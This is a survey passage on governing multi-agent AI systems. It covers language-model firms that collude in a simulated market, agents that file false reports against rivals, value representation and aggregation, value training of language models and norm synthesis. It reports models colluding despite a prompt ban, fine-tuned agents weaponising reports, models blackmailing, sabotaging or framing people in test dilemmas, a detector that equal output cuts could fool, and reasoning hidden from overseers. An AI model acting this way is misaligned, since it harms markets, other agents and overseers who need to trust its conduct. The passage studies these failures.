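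Firms in this position can earn more by dividing the market so that each sells mostly a different product. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that language models do this without being told to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings, including each model with itself. They ran each pairing 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

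In the *ungoverned* condition, the firms had only their profit goal. In the *constitutional* condition, the prompt also prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices, and warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions. Firms that disobeyed faced no penalty. This "constitution" is only prompt text, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn against confusing it with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training models on written principles.

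In the *institutional* condition, a program used fixed thresholds and no language model to check the public market data for signs of collusion, such as a firm concentrating on one product. A second program gave offenders escalating penalties, from a warning to fines and finally to suspension, during which a firm could not produce anything. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Firms could regain good standing by behaving competitively for a few rounds. Before each decision, each firm read a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

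The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts of both and 1 for a firm that makes only one.

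A firm with lower costs for one product has a reason to make more of it even without collusion. The researchers therefore compared specialisation and concentration with their values in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, where each firm's output is its best response to the other's. They sorted the runs into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run was severe if specialisation was more than 150% above its equilibrium value, if concentration was more than 80% above its own, or if specialisation was more than 100% above and concentration more than 50% above.

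| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above benchmark | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above benchmark (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Severe collusion occurred in 45 of the 90 ungoverned runs, compared with 40 of the runs with the written ban and 5 of the runs with sanctions. Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The ban lowered it from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but the tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself.

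The threat of sanctions did not stop the firms from colluding at first. The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs involved at least one of these. So the firms mostly changed their behavior after the institution acted.

The experiment is good evidence that these models did not reliably follow a ban that conflicted with their profit goal, though the ban itself also included an instruction to maximise profit. The experiment is weaker evidence that the fines made the difference, because the notices also gave firms an update every round on how they stood and advice to diversify. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

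The detector tracked concentration and specialisation, which also define the tiers, so a firm that had only learned to satisfy the detector would look competitive. If both firms cut their output of both products equally, prices would rise, but the run would still be placed in tier 0. Another of the detector's signals, which flags firms whose quantities stay unusually similar, might catch this. The drop in profit is not conclusive evidence that the firms competed more, because part of it came from the fines. All three models were small and from 2025, and stronger models might be better at following a ban or at evading a detector.

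### False reports against competitors

The detector in the Cournot market used public data and had no stake in the outcome. Without such data, a system may have to rely on agents reporting each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studied what happens when some of those agents are dishonest.

Three simulations ran for 15 rounds each. In the first, marketing agents wrote social media posts and competed for the votes of simulated users. In the second, chatbots competed to give the answer that users preferred. In the third, fishing companies shared a lake where overfishing could destroy the stock. The agents' prompts contained norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Agents could report each other for violations, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing afterward.

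Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. They prompted others with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to explicitly using reports as a weapon.

At first, the system removed every agent that anyone reported. The fine-tuned bad agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they also filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to, so good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery simulation, the fine-tuned bad agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was also self-interested, since overfishing by others reduced the bad agents' own catch. Agents prompted to win at all costs reported others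 less selectively, and so often that most of the fishing companies were removed within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then tested four other mechanisms:

- **Checked:** a small language model checks each report, and the system removes the accused agent only if the check confirms a violation.
- **Backfire:** the same, except that the system removes the reporter if the check rejects the report.
- **RepVote:** each agent has a reputation as a reporter, and the system checks an accusation only when the reputations of the agents behind it add up to at least 2/3.
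- **EscRepVote:** the same, but each further false report damages the reporter's reputation more than the last.

In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

Newcomers start with a reputation of 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough to trigger a check. However, an agent can offset false reports with true ones. After four of each, its reputation is still 6/11, or about 0.55. EscRepVote replaces f, the number of false reports, with k(1 + 2 + … + f), where k sets the severity. With k = 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 6/37, or about 0.16, and it would have to report a target five times to trigger a check by itself.

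Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each had removed over the rounds. They turned these shares into a score, where 1 means no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The table gives the scores for fine-tuned bad agents and for bad agents explicitly instructed to abuse reports.

| | Marketing, fine-tuned | Marketing, told to abuse | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Chatbots, told to abuse | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, told to abuse |
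|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all reported | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Backfire works very well against agents that constantly file false reports, because it quickly removes them. But it also removes good agents for an honest mistake or an error by the checker, and with the fine-tuned chatbots it did worse than chance. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report and just ignores that agent afterwards. It came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, which makes it the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of agents will join.

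These scores measure how well a mechanism picks out violators, not whether fear of removal deterred agents from breaking norms. Half the agents were good and half were bad, whereas most real systems probably contain a smaller share of bad ones. Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 10% of compliant agents. With 50 of each, it removes 30 violators and 5 compliant agents. With 5 violators and 95 compliant agents, it removes 3 violators and about 10 compliant agents.

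### Mistakes, blind spots and the enforcer

Wrongful sanctions are unfair and also weaken deterrence. If a compliant agent faces a sanction S with probability f, it loses an average of fS despite obeying the norm. When violations are detected with probability p, the sanction then deters them only if (p − f)S exceeds the gain from breaking the norm. With a gain of 10 and a detection chance of 0.25, a 5% chance of wrongful punishment raises the necessary sanction from 40 to 50, and a 15% chance raises it to 100. If f equals p, no sanction deters, because obeying does not reduce the chance of being sanctioned. The marketing and chatbot agents were close to this situation when the system removed every reported agent.

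An enforcer can avoid wrongful sanctions by requiring stronger evidence, but then it misses more violations. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their detector to raise few false alarms and accepted that it would overlook some collusion in the early rounds. Their institution also refused 244 requests to suspend a firm because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Harsher sanctions can make up for the missed cases, but they make each remaining wrongful sanction more damaging.

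An agent can break a norm without being to blame. The robot caught between the aisle and the fire door, for example, had no permitted action left. Noriega and colleagues therefore treat assigning blame as a separate problem from monitoring. To assign blame, an evaluator needs to know how the agent got into its situation as well as what it did.

The enforcer can also make mistakes or abuse its position. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues limit this risk by publishing every status, penalty and permitted step in advance. The program that applies sanctions can take only those steps, and it records each one in a log that allows additions but no changes. Outsiders can then check whether the enforcer followed its own rules, though not whether the thresholds were sensible. The weak point in Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms is the small model that checks reports. They acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker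 could target it directly, but their experiments did not test this.

Someone must also be able to remove an enforcer that fails, as with bob. The owner can do this in a closed warehouse, but participants in an open system have to accept an authority with that power. Noriega and colleagues mention marketplace operators, industry boards and governments as candidates. Owners who distrust a marketplace's operator can keep their agents out of it, but they cannot exempt a self-driving car from the traffic police.

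## How agents represent and share values

A warehouse needs fewer fines if safety is one of its robots' own goals. An agent that shares the goal behind a norm has less reason to look for ways around it, and it may also act sensibly where no norm applies. But first somebody has to define a value like "safety" in a form a program can use, and if several agents are to coordinate by it, their definitions have to be compatible.

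Much of the research on how agents represent and share values builds on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that apply across situations, whereas norms usually concern specific actions or situations. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies and other people. They also rank their values, and the ranking guides what they do when an action serves one value at the expense of another.

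Schwartz identifies ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for the welfare of all), benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle in which neighbouring values tend to support the same actions and opposite values conflict, as power does with universalism and tradition with hedonism. People can pursue both values in such a pair, but through different acts and at different times. A robot at the entrance to an aisle can choose only one act, so its program has to specify which value takes priority.

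Schwartz also ties values to feelings, which designers of agents leave out. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a view from moral psychology that fast intuitions drive most human moral judgments. But they argue that a program needs explicit values that it can calculate with, even if making them explicit simplifies them.

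### Labels, weights and goals

The simplest way to give an agent values is to label its options. A programmer might attach "safe" to the action of waiting and "fast" to the action of entering the aisle. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) calls such labels inert because a person assigns them and they are not part of the agent's reasoning. A label can also be wrong in a situation the programmer did not foresee, such as when the agent waits in front of a fire door.

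Labels don't settle what the agent should do when values conflict, so designers add a value ordering. This can be a strict ranking or a set of weights, and the two can lead to very different choices. Suppose a robot scores two routes from 0 to 1 on each value:

| Route | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Back corridor | 0.99 | 0.20 |

If safety strictly outranks progress, the robot takes the back corridor, because no gain in progress can make up for any loss of safety. With a weight of 0.8 on safety and 0.2 on progress, the main aisle scores 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.964 and the back corridor scores 0.832, so the robot takes the main aisle. It would take the back corridor only if the weight on safety were above roughly 0.986.

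Montes and colleagues propose representing a value as goals that depend on context. At work, gender equality might mean equal pay and career advancement for equal work, and at home it might mean an even division of chores. An agent can satisfy such a goal to different degrees, and it requires a higher degree when the value is more important in that context. For example, equal distribution of wealth could become a maximum for the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, which would be lower for an agent that gives equality a high priority.

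These thresholds work differently from both rankings and weights. If the robot's minimum safety score is 0.95, both routes are acceptable and it can choose the faster one, but if the minimum is 0.985, only the back corridor is acceptable. The targets in Cranefield and colleagues' meal-choosing robot had a similar effect, since satisfaction above the target brought no further benefit.

Montes and colleagues say that people keep complete control over what values mean in this design because people define the goals. This seems too optimistic, since designers can define goals only for contexts they have thought of. In a new context, the agent has the word "equality" but no goal that tells it what the word means. The proposal also does not specify where the values come from, and Montes and colleagues report no experiments with it.

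### The same words, the same ranking or the same reading

The term "shared values" is ambiguous because different designers may attach different goals to the same value. Agents can share the names of their values, the ranking of those values, or the interpretation of each value in a given situation. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents an agent's interpretations separately from its weights. In its example, four friends have to choose between a private car and car sharing. They agree that power, tradition and safety are the values that matter. Each friend rates both options on each value from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and gives each value a weight.

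The table shows the ratings for safety. The overall scores combine the ratings on all three values, each multiplied by its weight.

| Friend | Safety of private car | Safety of car sharing | Weight of safety | Overall score, private car | Overall score, car sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

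Friends 1 and 4 use the same words for their values but want opposite things, and agreeing on how to rank those values would not help. Friend 1 rates the private car 7 and car sharing 1 on every value, so the overall scores stay at 7 and 1 whatever the weights are. Friend 4's ratings are the reverse. They disagree only about how each option relates to each value.

Some differences of this kind are differences in information. Friend 2 considers a private car less safe because he doesn't think he drives well. The others could accept this without changing their idea of safety, and a message from him might bring their ratings closer. If one robot takes "safety" to mean low speed and another takes it to mean a large distance from others, their disagreement is deeper, and no message about the facts would resolve it.

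### Forming one value system from many

If a group needs a single value system, somebody has to combine the individual ones. Lera-Leri and colleagues developed a method based on ℓp-regression, which looks for the compromise that is closest to everybody's numbers. For a single rating, it chooses the x that minimises

Σ |x − xᵢ|ᵖ

where xᵢ is agent i's own rating. The choice of p determines what "closest" means. The four friends rated the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, which gives the following compromises:

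| p | Agreed rating | Sum of all distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| ∞ | 4 | 8 | 3 |

With p = 1, the method minimises the total distance, which Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues call the utilitarian principle. When each rating is a single number, the result is the median. Friend 1 could change the 7 to a 4 and the result would still be 3, so an agent gains nothing by exaggerating. As p grows, large distances count for more, and at p = ∞ the method minimises only the largest one. This egalitarian compromise protects the agent that is worst off, but it depends only on the two most extreme ratings. The result would not change if friend 3 gave a 5 instead of a 3, but friend 4 could raise it to 5 by giving a 3 instead of a 1. Depending on only two ratings is a serious weakness in an open system, where agents may misreport their values.

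People may judge the fairness of a compromise by other rules. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) considers the Nash product, which multiplies the agents' benefits instead of adding them as the utilitarian rule does. If one option gives two agents benefits of 9 and 1 and another gives them 5 and 4, the sum favours the first (10 against 9) and the product favours the second (20 against 9). When both rules favoured the same compromise, human participants mostly chose it too. GPT-4 did so less often, which suggests it used some other procedure. Newer models may do better, but a language model that mediates between agents should at least have to state which rule it applies.

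Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues object to forcing everyone into one compromise, since it may represent nobody well. In their method, the agents form groups without a central program:

1. Each agent starts with its own ratings and weights, and with a limit on how different another agent's may be.
2. It links up with agents that are within both sides' limits.
3. At each step, it moves its numbers towards those of its neighbours, and also back towards the ones it started with.
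4. It drops neighbours that are now too different and adds any that have come close enough.
5. Eventually the members of each linked group arrive at the same numbers.

The more an agent cares about a value, the more it loses by accepting a rating that differs from its own. If its own rating is xᵢ and its weight for the value is ωᵢ, the loss from accepting x is ((x − xᵢ)/(1 − ωᵢ))². If all four friends stayed in one group, their agreed rating for the safety of a private car would be about 3.1. Friend 2, who gives safety a weight of 0.6, would have about half of the influence on that rating, and friend 1 would have an eighth. Giving more influence to agents who care more makes sense, but it also gives agents a reason to overstate how much they care. An agent that does this loses influence on the other values, because its weights have to add up to 1.

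Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried the method on 876 people who had taken part in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. They already had estimates of how each participant weighed five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination, and which values mattered for which of six policies. The method sorted the participants into 45, 8, 3 or just 1 group, depending on how far they were assumed to be willing to move. The researchers preferred the version with 8 groups. One of these groups ranked becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy first among the policies, and another ranked it last. In a second test, on survey data about religion and family life from 36 European countries, the method produced 11, 2 or just 1 group.

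Participants were more satisfied with these agreements than with the single compromises from ℓp-regression, partly because the method maximises the same measure of satisfaction that the researchers used for the comparison. Smaller groups also nearly always fit their members better. Putting each of the 876 participants in a separate group would satisfy everyone perfectly, but without any agreement between them. The groups are useful for seeing where people differ, and the researchers suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas, which isn't an option for robots that have to share one aisle.

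### Learning values from choices

Few people can state their values in numbers, so some researchers try to infer them from choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that members of a society largely agree on what each value means, as the researchers think the medical profession does, but weigh the values differently. Their program therefore learns one shared interpretation of each value and a separate set of weights for each group.

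The program shows agents pairs of behaviours. It asks which of the two serves each value better and which the agent prefers overall. A neural network then learns to give each behaviour a score R so that the scores match the answers. The probability that an agent prefers behaviour τ to τ′ is

e^R(τ) / (e^R(τ) + e^R(τ′))

so a behaviour that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The program sorts the agents into groups and fits weights for each. It also learns to act according to those weights, and asks the agents about the resulting behaviour to correct its mistakes.

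The researchers tested this in two simulations. In the first, 15 firefighters weighed professionalism against proximity (here, saving lives at all costs) in five different ways. In the second, 28 agents weighed achievement (a car reaching its destination), comfort and pedestrian safety in 14 different ways. The table shows how often the learned models and an existing method, PbMORL, ordered a pair of behaviours as the agents did.

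| | New method | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preference | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 96.7% | 86.3% |
| Firefighters: proximity | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Car: overall preference | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Car: achievement | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| Car: safety | 88.3% | 75.0% |
| Car: comfort | 74.8% | 64.9% |

In the car simulation, PbMORL predicted overall preferences almost as well as the new method but misjudged safety twice as often. A model can therefore predict agents' choices without representing their values correctly, and it may then be wrong when those values conflict.

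The new method found only four to six groups among the 14 kinds of car agents, and usually four among the five kinds of firefighters, so it tends to merge similar value systems. The larger limitation is that all the simulated agents in each test shared one reading of every value, so we can't tell from the results how the method would deal with a society like the four friends, who disagree mainly about how to read the values.

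People's choices can also be misleading about the reasons behind them. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes a nonsense sentence to a chatbot. Two replies politely ask what it means, and a human rater prefers the longer one. A program might infer that people like detail, when the rater actually found the shorter reply dismissive. Asking about each value separately, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, reduces this problem if the right value is on the list. Bell and colleagues instead collect people's written reasons and their general statements about how AI should behave, then use language models to condense them into a constitution for training. Survey participants clearly preferred this constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about the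 same on standard benchmarks, although the one trained with people's reasons put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

### Values trained into language models

Developers of language models write down the values they want and then train models to act on them. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them roughly as follows:

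- **Faithfulness to human intent:** understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- **Harm minimization:** respecting firm safety boundaries and taking foreseeable consequences into account.
- **Honesty and transparency:** being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
- **Human agency:** strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.
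- **Care:** considering the situation of everyone the work affects, keeping to the social and professional norms that apply, and working reliably.

According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI made the change because models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. Alongside values, the Spec keeps firm boundaries and a "chain of command" that determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict. One of the values includes following norms.

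Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having "overdetermined answers", which teach little about difficult cases. Such examples are especially unhelpful for learning the value ordering, because if honesty, care and harm minimization all favour the same reply, the example is consistent with any weights. Two models that learned from it could still respond differently when the values conflict.

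How models learn values also affects how far the values carry over to new situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. In fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers compared several kinds of extra training:

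| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |

Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice achieved the same improvement as the last of these, which used 85 million tokens. These conversations are quite different from the test, in which the AI itself has to act. Claude rewrote each answer in them to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely; without this step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not improve behaviour on separate audits.

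Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. The evidence is fairly strong, but the answers with explanations came from a model given extra instructions, which may have improved the answers in other ways too.

Other results are less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models that read "aligned" documents before the final stages of training scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as models that read "misaligned" ones. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so both findings may be correct. Lindsey (2026), writing for a research team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*,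 says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Two agents may therefore share a value in the situations covered by their training and differ elsewhere, even if they run on the same model. These differences are also becoming harder to detect in advance. Lindsey reports that the recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so an operator who reads the agent's notes may not see which value determined its decision.

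### Why shared values leave both robots waiting

Better training would not remove every difficulty, because even perfectly shared values are not enough for agents to coordinate, as the two robots at the aisle illustrate. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes value alignment among several agents as an organisational problem of how they develop shared norms and ways to coordinate.

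Suppose both robots have the same values, rank safety strictly above progress, and agree completely on what those terms mean, but neither knows what the other will do. Let q be robot A's estimate of the probability that B enters at this step. Since A knows nothing about B's choice, q is greater than zero.

- If A enters, the probability of a collision is q.
- If A waits, the probability of a collision is zero.

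Under a strict ranking, A compares safety first and considers progress only to break a tie. Waiting is safer however small q is, so A waits. B reasons the same way and waits too. After seeing B wait once, A may lower its estimate of q. But no number of such observations makes it certain that B will wait again, so q never reaches zero and both robots wait forever.

Predicting each other from their shared values does not help the robots, because each would conclude that the other will wait, and both would enter.

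Replacing the strict ranking with weights would end the deadlock, but it would cause delays and occasional collisions. If the weights lead each robot to enter with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at every step, one of them gets through after about 500 steps on average, and about one encounter in 2,000 ends in a collision. If the robots instead follow the convention that the northbound robot goes first, that robot passes at the first step and there are no collisions.

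Shared values do not determine whether robot A or robot B should go first when both orders are equally safe and equally fast. If the robots also have the same view of the situation, they can at best derive the same probability of entering, and each must then decide at random using that probability.

Additional values help only if the robots differ in a way relevant to those values. If A carries medicine, B carries printer paper, and both value urgent deliveries, A should get priority. But this works only if B is told about the medicine and both agree on what counts as urgent. If both carry paper, urgency does not distinguish them. Valuing fairness might lead the robots to take turns, but it does not determine which goes first.

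### Whether conventions can do without agreed values

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue that a society needs workable conventions more than it needs agreed values. They compare society to a patchwork whose pieces don't have to match as long as the stitching holds. In their view, people with different values can live together if they consistently keep to shared ideas of what is appropriate. They say this discourages actions that lead to conflict, helps settle the conflicts that still occur, and frees resources for other things.

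When a robot that values speed meets a robot that values saving energy in an aisle, both can follow the convention "northbound first" without discovering that their values differ. This is a great advantage in an open system, where the makers of the agents may never agree on values. A convention is also easier to check than a value, since anyone can see which robot went first.

Leibo and colleagues anticipate the objection that their view is a form of relativism, in which any norm is as good as any other. They answer that although the content of norms can vary, the ways in which communities learn norms, adapt them and resolve conflicts can still be studied rigorously. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing general can be learned about norms, but a weaker one to the question of whether a particular convention is good, because a convention can be stable and prevent conflict while treating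 some of its followers badly.

The best reply comes from Montes and colleagues, who hold that a norm is moral only to the extent that its effects fit the values of the society's members. On their account, norms promote values and values legitimise norms. Suppose that robots from a small delivery firm always have to wait for those from a large one. Every robot knows what to do, there are no collisions, and the small firm may put up with it because fighting for the aisle would be worse. Anyone who objects to this convention has to appeal to something like fairness. Leibo and colleagues also rely on a value when they prioritise preventing conflict, although people with very different outlooks can accept that value.

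How much a group needs to agree on values depends on what is at stake in the choice of convention. In a warehouse with equal traffic both ways, agents need almost no agreement on values to choose between "northbound first" and "southbound first", because either convention works if everyone knows it. Where one convention benefits a large firm and another benefits a small one, the agents or their owners have to compare the consequences. If they share only the word "fairness", each firm may interpret it in its own favour.

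## How values are used to choose norms

The large and the small delivery firm can apply fairness once, to choose between rules such as "the large firm's robots go first" and "northbound first", and then have their robots follow the chosen rule. This saves working out what fairness requires every time two of the robots meet. Values are used to judge norms by their outcomes, and agents then act on the norms. The firms may still argue about fairness, but they do so before the robots enter the warehouse, and the robots only have to understand the rule.

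This approach rests on what Sierra (2021) calls a consequentialist view of values, which looks at the outcomes of actions. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, define the alignment of a set of norms N with a value v as

Algn(N, v) = E[ f_v(out(P_N)) ]

Here, P_N is a course of events that can happen under the norms, and out(P_N) is the state in which it ends. The function f_v scores this state from −1 (it strongly opposes the value) to 1 (it strongly promotes it), and E is the average over all possible courses of events, weighted by probability. Alignment is therefore how well, on average, the outcomes under the norms satisfy the value. It is a property of the norms, so a tax can be well aligned with equality even if no agent who pays it cares about equality.

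### A tax for three agents

In a constructed example, three agents hold 10, 20 and 60 coins and are considering a flat tax, which takes the same percentage from everyone and shares out the proceeds equally. They measure equality as one minus the Gini index. The index is the sum of the differences in holdings between all pairs of agents, counting each pair twice, divided by 2n² times the average holding, where n is the number of agents. The differences are 10, 40 and 50, so the index is 200/(2 × 9 × 30), or 0.37. A 10% tax leaves the average at 30 and shrinks every difference by 10%.

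| Tax | Coins afterwards | Gini index | Equality | Keeping one's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 60 | 0.370 | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 12, 21, 57 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 14, 22, 54 | 0.296 | 0.704 | 0.8 |

If the agents want equality to reach at least 0.70, they have to choose the 20% tax. The last column adds a second value, keeping one's earnings, which they score as the share of earnings that the tax does not take. Raising the tax from 10% to 20% increases the equality score by 0.037 and reduces the score for keeping one's earnings by 0.1. If equality has weight w and keeping one's earnings has weight 1 − w, the 20% tax has the higher weighted score only if 0.037w is greater than 0.1(1 − w), which requires w to be above about 0.73.

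Once the agents have chosen the 20% tax, they pay 2, 4 and 12 coins, and each receives 6. The richest agent knows exactly what it owes, even if it rejects equality. If the agents had only an instruction to promote equality, each would have to decide for itself how much to give and to whom.

### Choosing from a list of candidates

Legislators and designers often start with a list of proposed norms and have to choose a combination. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, have a program do this. It needs the following inputs:

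- the candidate norms, with a record of which ones are incompatible, which are interchangeable, and which are more general versions of others
- the cost of each norm, and a total budget
- a score for how much of the list each norm represents, which is at least as high for a general norm as for the specific norms it covers
- a ranking of the society's values, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a number from −1 to 1 for each norm and each value, which states how far the norm demotes or promotes the value.

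The variable xᵢ is 1 if the program chooses norm i and 0 if it does not. The constraint xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 stops the program from choosing both norms i and j when they are incompatible, when they are interchangeable, or when one is a more general version of the other. The program also cannot choose every specific version of a general norm, or go over budget. Among the remaining sets of norms, it looks for the one with the highest weighted sum of representation, unspent budget and support for values. Every quantity is a sum of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

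Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with border control at an airport. The first candidate norm lets all passengers cross freely. The other four respectively require all passengers to register their passports, all passengers to fill in a form, only locals to fill in the form, and only visitors to fill in the form. Free crossing promotes free movement and demotes safety, and the other four do the opposite. The society ranks free movement above safety, and the norms are chosen on values alone. They report two equally good solutions, which combine free crossing with a form for either locals or visitors.

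This result holds only if the program ignores demotion. If demotion counts, each norm requiring a form loses more on free movement than it gains on safety, and the best choice is free crossing alone. The reported combinations also make little sense, because they pair a form with free crossing, which is supposed to let passengers through "without any additional action". The program can avoid only the conflicts entered in its inputs, which list free crossing as incompatible with a form for everyone, but not with a form for locals or for visitors.

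Another weakness is that the choice of norms can depend on chance, because the program uses random numbers to turn the ranking of values into scores. Each value's score is a random number between 0 and 1, plus the scores of the values ranked immediately below it. Suppose free movement ranks immediately above safety, and the random numbers are 0.1 for free movement and 0.9 for safety. Safety then scores 0.9 and free movement 1.0, so two norms that promote safety outweigh one that promotes free movement. If the random numbers are swapped, safety scores only 0.1 and the free movement norm outweighs the other two, even though the society's ranking hasn't changed. Serramia and colleagues later presented a method that works with qualitative preferences in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020).

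Their 2018 experiments tested speed. In 27,000 runs without values, the hardest cases took about 1.6 seconds on average with 500 norms, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. Incompatible norms made the problem harder, while general norms made it easier, because choosing a general norm rules out all its specific versions. The researchers then added values to the hardest type of problem, which has no general norms. The table gives median times.

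| | 500 norms | 1,000 norms | 5,000 norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values | 1.67 s | 6.28 s | 199 s |
| Norms support values at random | 1.67 s | 6.82 s | 227 s |
| 80% of norms support the least preferred values | 1.67 s | 6.37 s | 191 s |

Values therefore add little time, and can save some if they let the program discard many norms early. This is fast enough for real consultations, such as the French website Parlement et Citoyens, which had collected 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017. But the tests used artificial links between norms and values, so they provide no evidence that the chosen norms would have the effects a society wants. Somebody has to supply the number for how far each norm promotes each value, and *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers often use such numbers without defining mathematically where they come from.

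### Testing norms in a simulation

Montes and Sierra get this number from a simulation. IRON also evaluated norms in simulation but checked only for collisions, whereas their method can use any value that can be expressed as a score for the final state.

Their example is a society of 200 agents who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. In each round, a program collects taxes, adds 5% to the total and pays it all out again. The norms contain twelve adjustable numbers: a tax rate for each fifth of the population by wealth, the share of the fund that each fifth receives, the probability of catching an evader (at most 50%), and the fine. After ten rounds, the program grades the outcome on two values:

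- **Equality** is 1 − 2 × the Gini index.
- **Fairness** is 2 × the share of evaders who are in the poorest fifth, − 1.

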